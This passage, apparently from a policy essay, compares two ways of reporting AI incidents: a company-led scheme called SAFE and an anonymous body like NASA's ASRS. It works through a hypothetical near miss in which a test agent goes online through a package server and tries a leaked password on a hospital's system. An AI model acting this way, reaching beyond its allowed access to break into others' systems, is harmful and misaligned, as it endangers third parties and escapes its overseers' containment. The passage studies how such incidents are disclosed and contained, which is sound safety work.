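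A detailed account of an escape could teach a criminal how to repeat it, and agents that search the web might find it too. It could also show competitors how a company tests its models and what those models can do. Both concerns are stronger for some lessons than for others. A jailbreak prompt mainly helps people who want to break the rules, while advice to disconnect a package server from the internet mainly helps people trying to contain agents.

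The recipient could therefore issue two versions. Organisations with similar systems would get the technical details at once, and everyone else would get the lesson after a repair or a fixed period, such as the 90 days that Project Zero allows for software flaws. Limiting early access to organisations that send in their own reports would give companies a selfish reason to take part. But it would be unfair to small users with nothing to report, so they should also get any urgent warning.

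### One near miss under two systems

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer is testing how well an agent can hack. The agent gets online through a package server and tries a leaked password on a hospital's computer. The hospital also requires a code from a phone, so the login fails and the agent stops trying. That afternoon an engineer notices the attempt in the logs.

Under SAFE, the company would first have to decide whether it must report the event. The agent never got into the hospital's system, so the company might have to report it only if it was a near miss that SAFE covers. If it was, and the deadlines ran from that Monday, the company would warn the hospital as soon as possible and send its confidential report by Friday 5 March. It would publish a preliminary account by 31 March, if it considered that appropriate, and describe its repairs by 30 May.

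If AI had a body like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, the engineer could send it a report without asking anyone for permission. Two analysts would read the report by Monday 8 March if they worked at NASA's usual speed. They could phone the engineer with questions, remove the names, and alert other developers and the maker of the package server.

| | SAFE | Body like ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to report | The company | The engineer |
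| Evidence | The agent's full records | The engineer's account |
| Warning to the hospital | Promptly, from the company | Perhaps, without naming the company |
| Public account | Possibly by 31 March, from the company | A lesson without names, on no fixed date |
| If managers want to keep it quiet | Probably no report | The report can still arrive |

If the managers are willing to share, SAFE does better, because the hospital gets a prompt warning and the analysts get a complete record. If they aren't willing, or if the company never joined, SAFE probably learns nothing. The ASRS-like body could still warn other developers within about a week, but it could not make the company warn the hospital or keep its logs.

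A reporting system could accept an engineer's report and then request the company's records, which the company would be legally required to preserve. But if the request was for logs from a specific day, such as 1 March, managers would realize that someone had talked, and might work out who. Whoever received the report could avoid this by routinely collecting random samples of logs from every developer and making sure that the next sample included that day.
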